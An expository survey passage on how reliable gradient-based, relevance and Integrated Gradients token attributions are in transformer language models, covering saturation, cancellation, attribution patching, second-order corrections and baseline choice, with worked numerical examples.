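# How reliable are gradient and relevance attributions over tokens in transformer language models?

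## What a token attribution measures

A token attribution scores each token in a language model's input by how much it mattered to a chosen output. Researchers use these scores to debug wrong answers and to look for bias, such as a CV screener whose ratings depend on the applicant's name. The scores that take the least computation come from derivatives. Software for training neural networks already computes derivatives, so one backward pass through the model gives a score for every token, however long the input. How far the scores can be trusted depends a good deal on what they are meant to measure, which the literature often leaves vague.

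Token attribution came from image classification. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) traces the idea to Simonyan and colleagues, who in 2013 took the derivative of a classifier's output with respect to each pixel and drew the result as a "saliency map", which is why papers on text still use the word saliency. Other methods soon followed. One multiplies the derivative by the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network under fixed sharing rules, and Integrated Gradients averages derivatives along a path of inputs. Researchers then applied all of these methods to language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that the gradient-based ones each explain a single number, such as one class score or the log-likelihood of one token.

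### One sentence through a transformer

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives the example "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", after which the transformer being studied predicted "are". The prefix contains one plural noun and two singular ones, and the singular "Europe" comes immediately before the verb. To get the agreement right for the right reason, the model has to use information about "companies" from several words earlier.

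*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes text. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. We assume here that each word is one token. A learned table then supplies a vector for each token, called its embedding. We write the embedding of token i as eᵢ and its number of entries as d. For a seven-word input, seven vectors enter the first layer. From then on, each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every later component adds its output to it. These additions are called residual connections.

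Attention moves information between positions. At each position an attention head multiplies the running vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. For position i the head then computes

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √m), and output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where m is the length of the query and key vectors and j runs over the positions up to and including i. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. If the scaled scores came to 3 for "companies" and 1 for each of the other six tokens, "companies" would get a weight of about 0.55 and each of the others about 0.075. One more matrix maps the weighted sum of values back to length d, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

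A change to the embedding of "companies" can therefore affect the last position through the value that the head passes along and through the key, which alters how much weight every token receives. A plain derivative includes both effects, but several relevance methods deliberately leave out the second.

A feed-forward block follows attention and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Modern models apply LayerNorm before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (Llama 2 and others use a variant that does not subtract the mean.) The division makes LayerNorm non-linear because the divisor depends on the input, so doubling every number in the vector leaves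 the result unchanged.

An unembedding matrix then turns the final vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model outputs "are" if that token has the highest probability or, when the output is sampled at random from the probabilities, if that token is drawn.

The GPT family uses a decoder-only design. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, distinguish this design from encoder-only models such as BERT, which suit tasks like text classification. In an encoder, each position can use the words on both sides of it, and the attribution usually explains the logit of a class such as "positive review". Ferrando and colleagues note that earlier surveys of interpretability for text dealt mainly with encoders, so much of the older evidence comes from models that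 do not generate text.

### From a derivative to one score per token

Someone who wants an attribution must first pick the target output f, the single number to explain. Say it is the logit of "are". The derivative of f with respect to the embedding of token i is a vector of d numbers:

gᵢ = ∂f / ∂eᵢ.

Nobody wants d numbers per token, so something has to reduce the vector to one. Two reductions dominate:

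gradient attribution of token i = ‖gᵢ‖

Gradient×Input of token i = gᵢ · eᵢ

The norm is usually L1 (the sum of the absolute values) or L2 (ordinary length). It measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the most effective direction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) stresses that a norm, because it is never negative, cannot separate words that count for a prediction from words that count against it. The dot product in Gradient×Input keeps the sign.

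The L1 norm of the gradient and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose, in two dimensions, that token A has gradient (3, −3) and embedding (1, 1), and token B has gradient (1, 0) and embedding (2, 0). The L1 norm is 6 for A and 1 for B. The dot product is 0 for A, because its two terms cancel, and 2 for B. Methods with the same name can also use different reductions. *GlobEnc* (2022) uses the name gradient×input for the L2 norm of the elementwise product, which is about 4.2 for A and 2 for B and so ranks A first again. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses the same name for the dot product.

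Ding and Koehn measured how much the choice between the dot product and the norm matters. In their test, nouns that agree in number or gender with the predicted word are "cues" and the other nouns are "attractors". When the model predicts correctly, an attribution passes if the highest-scoring cue beats the highest-scoring attractor. They took gradients from a transformer with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On newspaper sentences the dot product passed 84.2% of the time and the norm 59.2%. On template sentences about gender the figures were 99.4% and 43.7%. With plain gradients the gaps were smaller, and the norm did slightly better on the newspaper sentences (60.4% against 55.1%). Part of the difference comes from the test itself, in which "U.S." and "Europe" should receive negative scores when the prediction is "are", and a norm cannot be negative.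 Still, with the same model and the same SmoothGrad gradients, a choice that many papers cover in half a sentence changed the pass rate by at least 25 points.

An attribution also depends on which output it explains. Ding and Koehn give the prefix "At the polling station people", followed by "vote". The word "people" makes the verb plural, while "polling station" makes "vote" likelier than "sing", and the logit of "vote" combines the two influences. Logits have a second problem. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a token that raises all logits equally can get a high score without affecting the prediction. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, partly avoid both problems by explaining the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Anything common to both logits then cancels,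 but the attribution depends on which alternative the researcher chose.

### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

People use token attributions to measure at least three different things. Sensitivity is how the output would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. Contribution is each token's share of the output, with the shares adding up to the whole. Removal effect is how much the output would change if the token were absent. Leave-one-out (LOO) measures this directly by running the model with and without the token and subtracting one output from the other.

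Sensitivity and contribution have different units, since a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and a contribution is an amount of output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) illustrates the difference with the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The derivatives there are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. But the output is 1 and all of it comes from the cosine term, so the contribution belongs to x₂. Both answers are correct. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same mismatch in a fitted model, where the gradient scores for three linear inputs were about 1 whatever values those inputs took. Those scores describe the slope of the model but don't show how much an input added to a particular prediction.

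The gradient alone is a rate, but multiplying it by the input gives a quantity in the output's units. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats this product as an estimate of a change in output. For a linear function with no constant term, the estimate is exact, and Gradient×Input gives both a feature's contribution and the effect of removing it. Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, say that attributions of small changes and of a feature's whole effect converge only when the model is linear. Transformers are far from linear, so the two kinds of attribution generally differ.

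A very small function shows what goes wrong. Let

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

The example comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who draw it as a small network. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 and the output is 1. The sum is past the point where the function goes flat, so both derivatives are 0, and so are both Gradient×Input scores. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so the leave-one-out score of x₁ is 0. By symmetry, the score of x₂ is also 0. Setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0.

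Two standard methods thus give each input a score of zero, even though the inputs together account for the whole output. The zeros are correct in that neither a small change to x₁ nor its removal would change the output. They don't show that the model did not use x₁, although people tend to conclude this. Ferrando and colleagues draw the same inference when they describe the leave-one-out rule: if removing a token does not change the output, the token had no influence. That inference fails whenever a second token can do the same job, which is common in text. For example, a model may well behave like this function when it reads a review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable".

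The answer is different for contribution. If we start from (0, 0) and add the inputs one at a time, whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a contribution of ½, and the two contributions add up to the output. This average is the Shapley value from game theory.

The running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is evidence against treating contribution as the right notion and the other two as poor substitutes. The function is f = x₁x₂, again at (1, 1), where the output is again 1.

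| Question | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| What would a tiny change do? (gradient) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| What would removing one input do? (leave-one-out) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| What share does each input have, starting from (0, 0)? | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

In the product, removing either input reduces the output to zero, so each leave-one-out score is 1 and the two scores sum to twice the output. In the minimum, either input is enough without the other, so each leave-one-out score is 0. This difference is large for someone auditing a model, but the contribution scores are identical in the two cases. Which attribution is right depends on whether the auditor wants to know what contributed to the output or what it would take to change it.

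Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that no saliency map can satisfy both a weak requirement of local attribution and the requirement that scores add up to the change in output. For example, in a network made of linear pieces, a score that depends only on the local piece stays constant as the input moves across that piece. The output goes on changing, so the scores cannot keep adding up to that change.

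### What changes when the input is text

The gradient describes how a model's output responds to a very small change in its input. A pixel can become slightly brighter and still be a pixel, but tokens come from a fixed list, so a slightly changed token embedding no longer matches any token. For example, the vector halfway between the embeddings of "company" and "companies" belongs to no entry in the vocabulary, and no typed text can put it into the model.

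If a real word with embedding e′ replaces token i, gᵢ · (e′ − eᵢ) estimates how the output would change. The two embeddings are far apart, so the estimate is good only if the function is nearly linear all the way between them. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that Gradient×Input implicitly uses the all-zeros vector as its reference, so it relies on a similar extrapolation towards that vector. Zero represents a black background in many image datasets, but it usually has no particular meaning in embedding space.

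Leave-one-out avoids impossible vectors but has other problems. Deleting "companies" shifts every later word one place to the left and leaves the ungrammatical "U.S. wanting to expand in Europe", so part of the change in output may come from the odd text. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the positions intact, but GPT-type models are usually trained on text without mask tokens. Leave-one-out is also slow because every token needs its own run of the model, which is the main reason gradients remain attractive for long inputs.

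A language model makes a new prediction for every token it generates, while an image classifier makes one per image. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt involves 200 target outputs, the first with 1,000 input tokens and the last with 1,199, or about 220,000 scores. There is no agreed way to combine these scores or choose among them. Earlier tokens of the answer also serve as inputs to later ones. If the attribution for the 150th token assigns most of the score to the 149th, the prompt may still have been decisive through its effect on the 149th, but the derivative misses that effect because it does not pass back through the discrete choice of a token. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, partly because it is unclear whether the proper unit is a part of a word, a token, a span or a document.

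### Faithful, plausible and fragile

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Ding and Koehn, who take the distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, give an example where the two may differ. A small transformer had to choose the number of the verb for a sentence that begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". It correctly chose the singular, but every attribution method they tried gave the top score to a singular noun other than the grammatical subject, "fact". A grammarian would call these attributions wrong, but the model may have relied on "recovery" and got the right answer by luck. In that case, the attributions were faithful and the model was at fault. An auditor looking for a model's bad reasons needs to distinguish unfaithful attributions from faithful ones that reveal bad reasons,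 and can't do this by comparing scores with human judgement.

Faithfulness is harder to test, because there is no independent record of how the model reached its prediction. Ding and Koehn instead test whether scores stay consistent under changes that should leave the model's mechanism alone, such as replacing "the nun" and "the son" with "the woman" and "the boy" before "because she". SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients nearly always gave more plausible scores than plain gradients, but often not more consistent ones. However, a method that scored tokens purely by position would be perfectly consistent under such swaps and reveal nothing about the model.

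Critics who call attributions fragile may have any of five faults in mind.

- The score can be blind where the gradient vanishes, a condition known as saturation. Sarpong and Commey's example is f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output has climbed from 0 to 0.993, while the gradient has shrunk to 0.034.
- It can depend on an arbitrary reference. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if the starting point is (0, 0) and gives all of it to x₂ if the starting point is (1, 0).
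- It can depend on how someone wrote the function. The expressions min(1, x₁ + x₂) and 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) are equal for every input, so their gradients are equal too. A rule that shares out credit step by step works through different steps in the two versions and may return different scores.
- It can be unstable under harmless changes, so that a swapped synonym or an invisible adjustment rearranges the scores while the prediction stays put.
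- It can be insensitive to the model, so that the picture hardly changes even after someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers. Randomisation tests look for this.

A method can have one of these faults without having another. The plain gradient misses a token's influence under saturation, but it needs no reference point and gives the same scores to models that compute the same function. Integrated Gradients largely fixes the saturation problem but needs a reference point. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a reference is not a failure if the researcher states the reference and does not present the result as the only possible one, since different references correspond to different questions. That seems right for reference dependence, the second fault on the list, but the argument helps much less with the last fault, because a score that ignores the trained weights does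 not explain the model, however carefully the researcher reports the settings.

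## Saturated gradients in attention and output layers

Derivatives can approach zero in three places in a transformer: the softmax at the output, the softmax inside each attention head, and the non-linear functions in the feed-forward blocks. Researchers can avoid the output softmax by explaining logits instead of probabilities. The attention softmax is harder to avoid because every output depends on it.

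### The softmax at the output

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, "are" and "is", and let z be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The probability of "are" is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and its derivative is

dp/dz = p(1 − p).

When a model computes a probability p by applying a sigmoid to a logit z, the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99. By the chain rule, the gradient of p with respect to any token's embedding is the gradient of z times p(1 − p). Every token therefore gets a score about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, even if each token has the same effect on z.

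| Target output | Derivative with respect to z | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Log-probability, log p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Logit difference, z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The log-probability flattens only when the model is confident in the token being explained. This is usually the case because people mostly want to explain the token the model chose.

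Because of this flatness, gradients can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a token. Suppose masking "companies" would lower p from 0.99 to 0.5, so that z falls from about 4.6 to 0. The gradient of the probability predicts a fall of 0.046, but the actual fall is 0.49. The gradient of the log-probability also predicts 0.046, but the actual fall is 0.68. If the target output is z itself, this last step of the model adds no error.

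The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token in a prompt, though, so in the two-token case all three targets rank the tokens identically. The factor matters when someone compares prompts or adds up scores over a generated answer. If the model generates one token at p = 0.5 and the next at p = 0.99, a sum of probability gradients gives the second about 1/25 the weight of the first, although the prompt may have influenced both equally.

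### Which output to explain

With a full vocabulary, the target output also affects the ranking. Write z_t for the logit of the token being explained and p_k for the probability of each alternative k. Differentiating the softmax gives

∇ log p_t = Σ_{k≠t} p_k ∇(z_t − z_k).

The gradient of a token's log-probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logit differences between that token and each alternative, where the weights are the alternatives' probabilities. Suppose that after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" the model gives "are" a probability of 0.90, "were" 0.08 and "is" 0.02. Then 80% of the weight falls on the difference between "are" and "were", which is a difference in tense. An auditor who wanted to know how the model got the plural would get an attribution that is mostly about tense. The gradient of the probability is the same vector multiplied by p_t, so it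 ranks the input tokens the same way.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* uses the logit difference, here "are" minus "is", which is the only term the auditor cares about. Using this difference also removes the weight of 0.02, so confidence no longer shrinks the score. The plain logit of "are" also avoids the flat part of the softmax, but it includes whatever raises all the logits together.

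Sometimes no single alternative is the right one. A translator might begin a sentence in five acceptable ways, and a score for one of them explains little about the other four. *Jacobian Scopes* offers methods that explain the whole predicted distribution. The obvious approach would be to take the gradient of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. But the divergence is zero at the actual input and can only rise from there, so its gradient at that point is exactly zero. A method called Fisher Scope therefore uses the second-order term. It looks for the direction in the model's final hidden vector along which a small step changes the distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of

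F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where W is the unembedding matrix and p the vector of probabilities. The score of a token is the norm of the gradient of the hidden vector's component along that direction, and one backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. A companion method, Temperature Scope, takes the gradient of the hidden vector's length. A longer vector scales up all the logits and makes the distribution more peaked, so this score concerns the model's confidence.

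With only two candidate output tokens, the leading eigenvector of F points along the difference between their rows of W, so Fisher Scope ranks input tokens exactly as the norm of the contrastive gradient does. F is scaled by p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model grows confident, but Fisher Scope uses only the eigenvector's direction, so saturation in the output softmax no longer shrinks the scores. Below the final hidden vector, Fisher Scope still uses ordinary derivatives, so it does not correct for saturated attention.

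The researchers tested these methods on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. They set the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of token embeddings to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The models had to supply the last word of a narrative passage in one task and of an English translation from German in the other, with 1,000 texts each. The best new method significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but most margins were small. For Llama-3.2 1B on the narrative passages, removing the tokens chosen by Fisher Scope lowered the log-probability by 1.32, compared with 1.28 for Gradient×Input and 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens. The count of 10 somewhat favours the new methods, because the researchers picked the best new and old methods using the same texts on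 which they then tested the difference, and they had three new methods to pick from but only two old ones.

In some cases, the deletion method mattered more than the target output. For Gemma-3 1B on the narrative passages, Fisher Scope scored 1.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.69 when deleted tokens were replaced with zeros, but 0.80 and 0.81 when they were replaced with padding tokens. Still, methods with no information about the correct token did at least as well as methods that target it, so people who don't know which alternative to contrast may lose little by explaining the output distribution instead.

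### The softmax inside attention

An attention head might give "companies" a weight of 0.98 and "Europe" a weight of 0.02. With two tokens, the weights depend only on the difference between their scores, which here is ln 49, or about 3.89. The derivative of the weight on "companies" with respect to that token's score is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

A change of wording might swap the two scores, which would move their difference from 3.89 to −3.89, a change of −7.78. The gradient predicts that the weight on "companies" will then change by 0.0196 × −7.78 = −0.15, but it actually changes by −0.96, from 0.98 to 0.02. This problem does not depend on the number of tokens. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that whenever only one key varies, the softmax reduces to the same S-shaped curve, and a straight line fits that curve badly if either end of the change lies on a flat part.

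The head's output is 0.98 times the value vector of "companies" plus 0.02 times that of "Europe". A change in the value vector of "companies" therefore reaches the output at 98% strength. The gradient captures this effect, but it barely reflects how "companies" came to have such a high attention weight. "Europe" gets little credit by either route, since its factor is 0.02 through the value and 0.0196 through the key. This accurately describes the effect of tiny changes, but a different noun in place of "Europe" might have received most of the attention weight.

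A saturated head rarely reduces a token's whole gradient to zero, because the rest still flows through other heads and the residual connections. More often, the token gets a plausible score that is missing one part, and readers can't detect the omission from the scores alone.

The activation functions in feed-forward blocks also have flat regions. ReLU, max(0, x), has a derivative of zero for every negative input, and the smoother functions in more recent models have derivatives close to zero for strongly negative inputs.

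### Cancellation and noise

A score can also be near zero when nothing is saturated. A component of the model often affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the gradient adds these effects together. Suppose the direct effect raises the target output by 10 and the indirect effect lowers it by 9, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but puts the indirect effect at −9.99, an error of 11%, the estimate is 0.01, which is a hundred times too small. Kramár and colleagues call this cancellation. If the two effects really were +10 and −10, zero would be the correct total effect of removing the component, even though each effect is large.

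Blocking one route distinguishes cancellation from saturation. The score rises sharply if the routes' effects were cancelling, but stays small if the gradients along the routes are near zero.

Gradients can also be noisy, which is a separate problem from saturation. In 2017 Balduzzi and colleagues coined the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that vary so erratically between nearby inputs that they resemble random noise. Such a gradient can be large, and it is correct at the exact input, but a slightly different input would give a different ranking of the tokens.

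SmoothGrad suits this last problem because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which evens out erratic variation and leaves the slope of a smoothed version of the function. It helps less with saturation. In the attention example, if noise on the embeddings makes the score difference vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average derivative rises from 0.0196 to about 0.03. It would have to be 0.123 to predict the swap correctly, and no amount of noise raises it much above 0.06. Averaging doesn't remove cancellation either, because two routes that oppose each other in every noisy copy still oppose each other in the average. Adding more noise to escape a flat region also means explaining the model's behaviour on vectors further from any real text.

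### Attribution patching and AtP*

The best measurements of saturation and cancellation in language models come from work on the models' internal components, where researchers can check the gradient against the exact effect measured by activation patching. This method uses two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". The researcher runs the model on the first, replaces one internal activation with its value from the second, and records the change in the target output. Every component needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, since each neuron counts once per position.

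Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a gradient estimate. For a component with activation n it computes

(n_reference − n_actual) · ∂f/∂n.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, the estimate is Gradient×Input with another prompt's activation, instead of zero, as the reference. If the component is a token's embedding, the estimate for replacing one word with another is gᵢ · (e′ − eᵢ). Errors in attribution patching are therefore likely to affect token scores from the same backward pass too.

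The team tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for false negatives, which are components with a large true effect but a small estimated one. In the 12-billion-parameter model, with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, they found many false negatives among queries and keys. Replacing many of these greatly changed an attention weight, as one would expect if a saturated softmax was the cause.

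The improved method, AtP*, makes two changes. The first, for queries and keys, is to compute the attention weights exactly with the replacement query or key in place, then multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In the example above, it would use the true change of −0.96 instead of the −0.15 that the gradient predicts. It uses a linear estimate only for the part of the model after the attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

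The second change, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. It runs the backward pass once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example of +10 and −9.99, if one layer carries the whole indirect effect, the pass that drops that layer gives an estimate of 10. With 36 layers, the average is about 0.3. This is still well below the true effect of 1, but it is 30 times the original estimate, so the component is much less likely to be missed. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the result no longer shows which tokens counted against a prediction.

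GradDrop corrected the worst false negatives among the neurons. To check that cancellation had caused them, the team divided the direct effect of three such neurons by their total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, effects through other routes cancelled more than nine-tenths of the direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been among indirect routes.

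Even without these changes, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative the team tried, including methods that patch random groups of components. False negatives were a small minority, and the estimates were only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text snippets. GradDrop helped less when the team averaged over many prompt pairs, since cancellation tended to depend on the particular pair. However, the team used few prompts because measuring exact effects takes a lot of compute. They used the negative log-probability as the target output rather than the difference between two logits, which they note is linear in the final logits and might have favored the gradient method.

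The results are encouraging for using gradients to shortlist candidates. Real activation patching was then run on the top candidates, which exposes false positives, so only false negatives can go undetected. Readers of token heat maps usually don't have this second check.

### Adding second-order terms

If a straight line fits the model badly, one could fit a parabola. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do this for attribution patching. Write δ for the change in an activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the target output, known as the Hessian. Their corrected estimate is

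∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is far too large to write out, but two backward passes are enough to compute the product Hδ. The whole correction takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass.

In the attention example, the second-order term is −0.57. Adding it to the first-order term of −0.15 gives −0.72, which is much closer to the true change of −0.96. But for a longer move of −12, the second-order approximation predicts a change of −1.59, which is impossible because a weight of 0.98 can't fall by more than 0.98. To avoid this, Zhang and Wang split the move into several short steps and correct each one.

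The tested models had between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The error in the table is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

| Model and task | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five steps |
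|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the parabola overshot. On factual recall, even five steps left the estimates for the most important components off by about half the range, so curvature near the starting point evidently explains only part of the error there. Integrated Gradients, run along the same path, reached similar accuracy in the smaller models, but for the 8-billion model it would have needed about 25 days of GPU time per task.

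For example, one attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by true effect on the name task but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction raises its rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also argue that local repairs like the one in AtP* are incomplete, because most of the curvature arises in the rest of the network. They found that the curvature of the whole network along a patch was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. This seems a good argument against correcting a neuron with its own second derivative. It is weaker against AtP*, because AtP* recomputes the attention softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature, and because they left AtP* out of their comparison.

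Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, bring second derivatives to token scores. Their argument is that a function can have a gradient of zero at the input and still respond to a larger change, and that a second-order term picks up this response. The argument doesn't hold for their own worked example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). The function is completely flat around that point, so its second derivatives are zero as well. Smooth functions behave similarly. For log(1 + eˣ) at x = −5, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.0067. A second derivative helps when it multiplies the square of a large move, as in Zhang and Wang's formula, but HETA does not multiply it by any move. The score of token i is

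Mᵢ (β Sᵢ + γ Kᵢ).

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention-weighted information flow to the predicted position. Sᵢ measures the size of the second derivatives, and Kᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. Both weights, β and γ, are 0.5. In the main formula, Sᵢ covers only second derivatives within the embedding of token i, so it misses interactions between tokens. For the function x₁x₂, Sᵢ would be zero for both inputs.

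The tests cover four models: Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium 14B and Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers perturbed inputs from three existing datasets according to each method's scores and measured how far the predicted distribution shifted. On one of these measures, HETA scored 10.3 for GPT-J on a dataset about long-range dependencies, while the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. The researchers also built 2,000 paragraphs that join an irrelevant story segment to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and HETA again did far better than the other methods.

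These gains may be overstated, for several reasons. HETA's score already includes the effect of masking each token, and the tests favor methods that predict the effect of disturbing the input. On the science paragraphs, the measure is the share of attribution on the evidence minus the share on the story. The shares sum to 1, so the measure cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports 5.10 for HETA on Llama. On a more standard deletion test with GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, a method called GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. HETA's lead over GiLOT is well within the reported variation between runs of up to 0.04.

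The fairest test of HETA's second derivatives is to remove them and keep the rest of the method. In one test, the researchers replaced the answer with a plausible alternative and deleted tokens in order of score. Full HETA scored 0.63, HETA without second derivatives 0.53, and the best competing method 0.44. The second derivatives therefore seem to help, but HETA kept nearly half of its lead without them. In a separate deletion test, replacing them with squared gradients had a similar effect, lowering the score from 0.61 to 0.52.

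Pramanik and colleagues report that the version with the masking term takes 455 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens with GPT-J on a single A100 GPU, or about half a second per input, against 240 seconds in total for the squared-gradient version. But masking each token in turn requires 512 runs of a 6-billion-parameter model per input. At the GPU's peak speed, that would take about 10 seconds, or 5 if the program reuses its results for the text before the masked token. This makes it unclear whether the timed version masked every token. If it did not, the full method takes longer than reported, and a user with enough computing time for it could run leave-one-out instead.

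## The choice of baseline in embedding space

Second-order corrections repair a saturated gradient by using more information about the model near the input. Integrated Gradients (IG) instead collects gradients from other inputs, where the function may still be steep. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on images, text and molecules. IG needs a starting point, called the baseline, that represents "no information". A black image is a fairly natural choice for photographs, but text has no obvious equivalent.

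### Averaging gradients along a line

Let x be the input, b the baseline and f the target output. IG moves in a straight line from b to x and averages the gradient on the way. The score of the k-th input number is

IG_k = (x_k − b_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_k (b + α(x − b)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

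IG_k ≈ (x_k − b_k) · (1/m) · Σ_{s=1..m} ∂f/∂x_k (b + (s/m)(x − b)).

An embedding has d numbers, so a token's score is the sum of d such terms. This resembles Gradient×Input, except that the gradient is an average and the input is measured from the baseline b instead of from zero.

IG scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(b). This follows from the chain rule. As α grows, f changes at a rate of Σ_k (x_k − b_k) · ∂f/∂x_k. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to 1 gives the total change in f, and each IG score is the integral of one term in the sum.

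The gradient and leave-one-out both gave zeros for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 halfway along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1). Both partial derivatives are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each input gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in output.

Researchers can also use completeness to check whether they have used enough points. With 25 points, 12 fall on the steep half, so each input scores 0.48 and the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually brought the total to within 5% of the right value. For a translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 points.

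Completeness fixes only the total of the scores. Any path from b to x satisfies it, but different paths can split the total differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line, so IG gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have the same values and play the same role.

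### Candidates for "no word"

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zeros vector as the baseline for text. They admit that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. With this baseline, their attributions for a model that classifies questions identified sensible triggers such as "how many", but also a bad one, the name "charles", which counted towards classifying a question as yes/no.

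That classifier was a convolutional network, and the translation model was a recurrent one. The argument from length is weaker for some transformers because LayerNorm removes the length of its input. If a model adds nothing to the embedding before its first LayerNorm, shrinking the embedding to a tenth of its length leaves the input to the first block unchanged, so the block does not receive a weaker signal of the word. The exception is a vector so short that the small constant in LayerNorm's divisor matters. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding first, so a zero embedding leaves a position with no word in it, which is closer to what the method requires.

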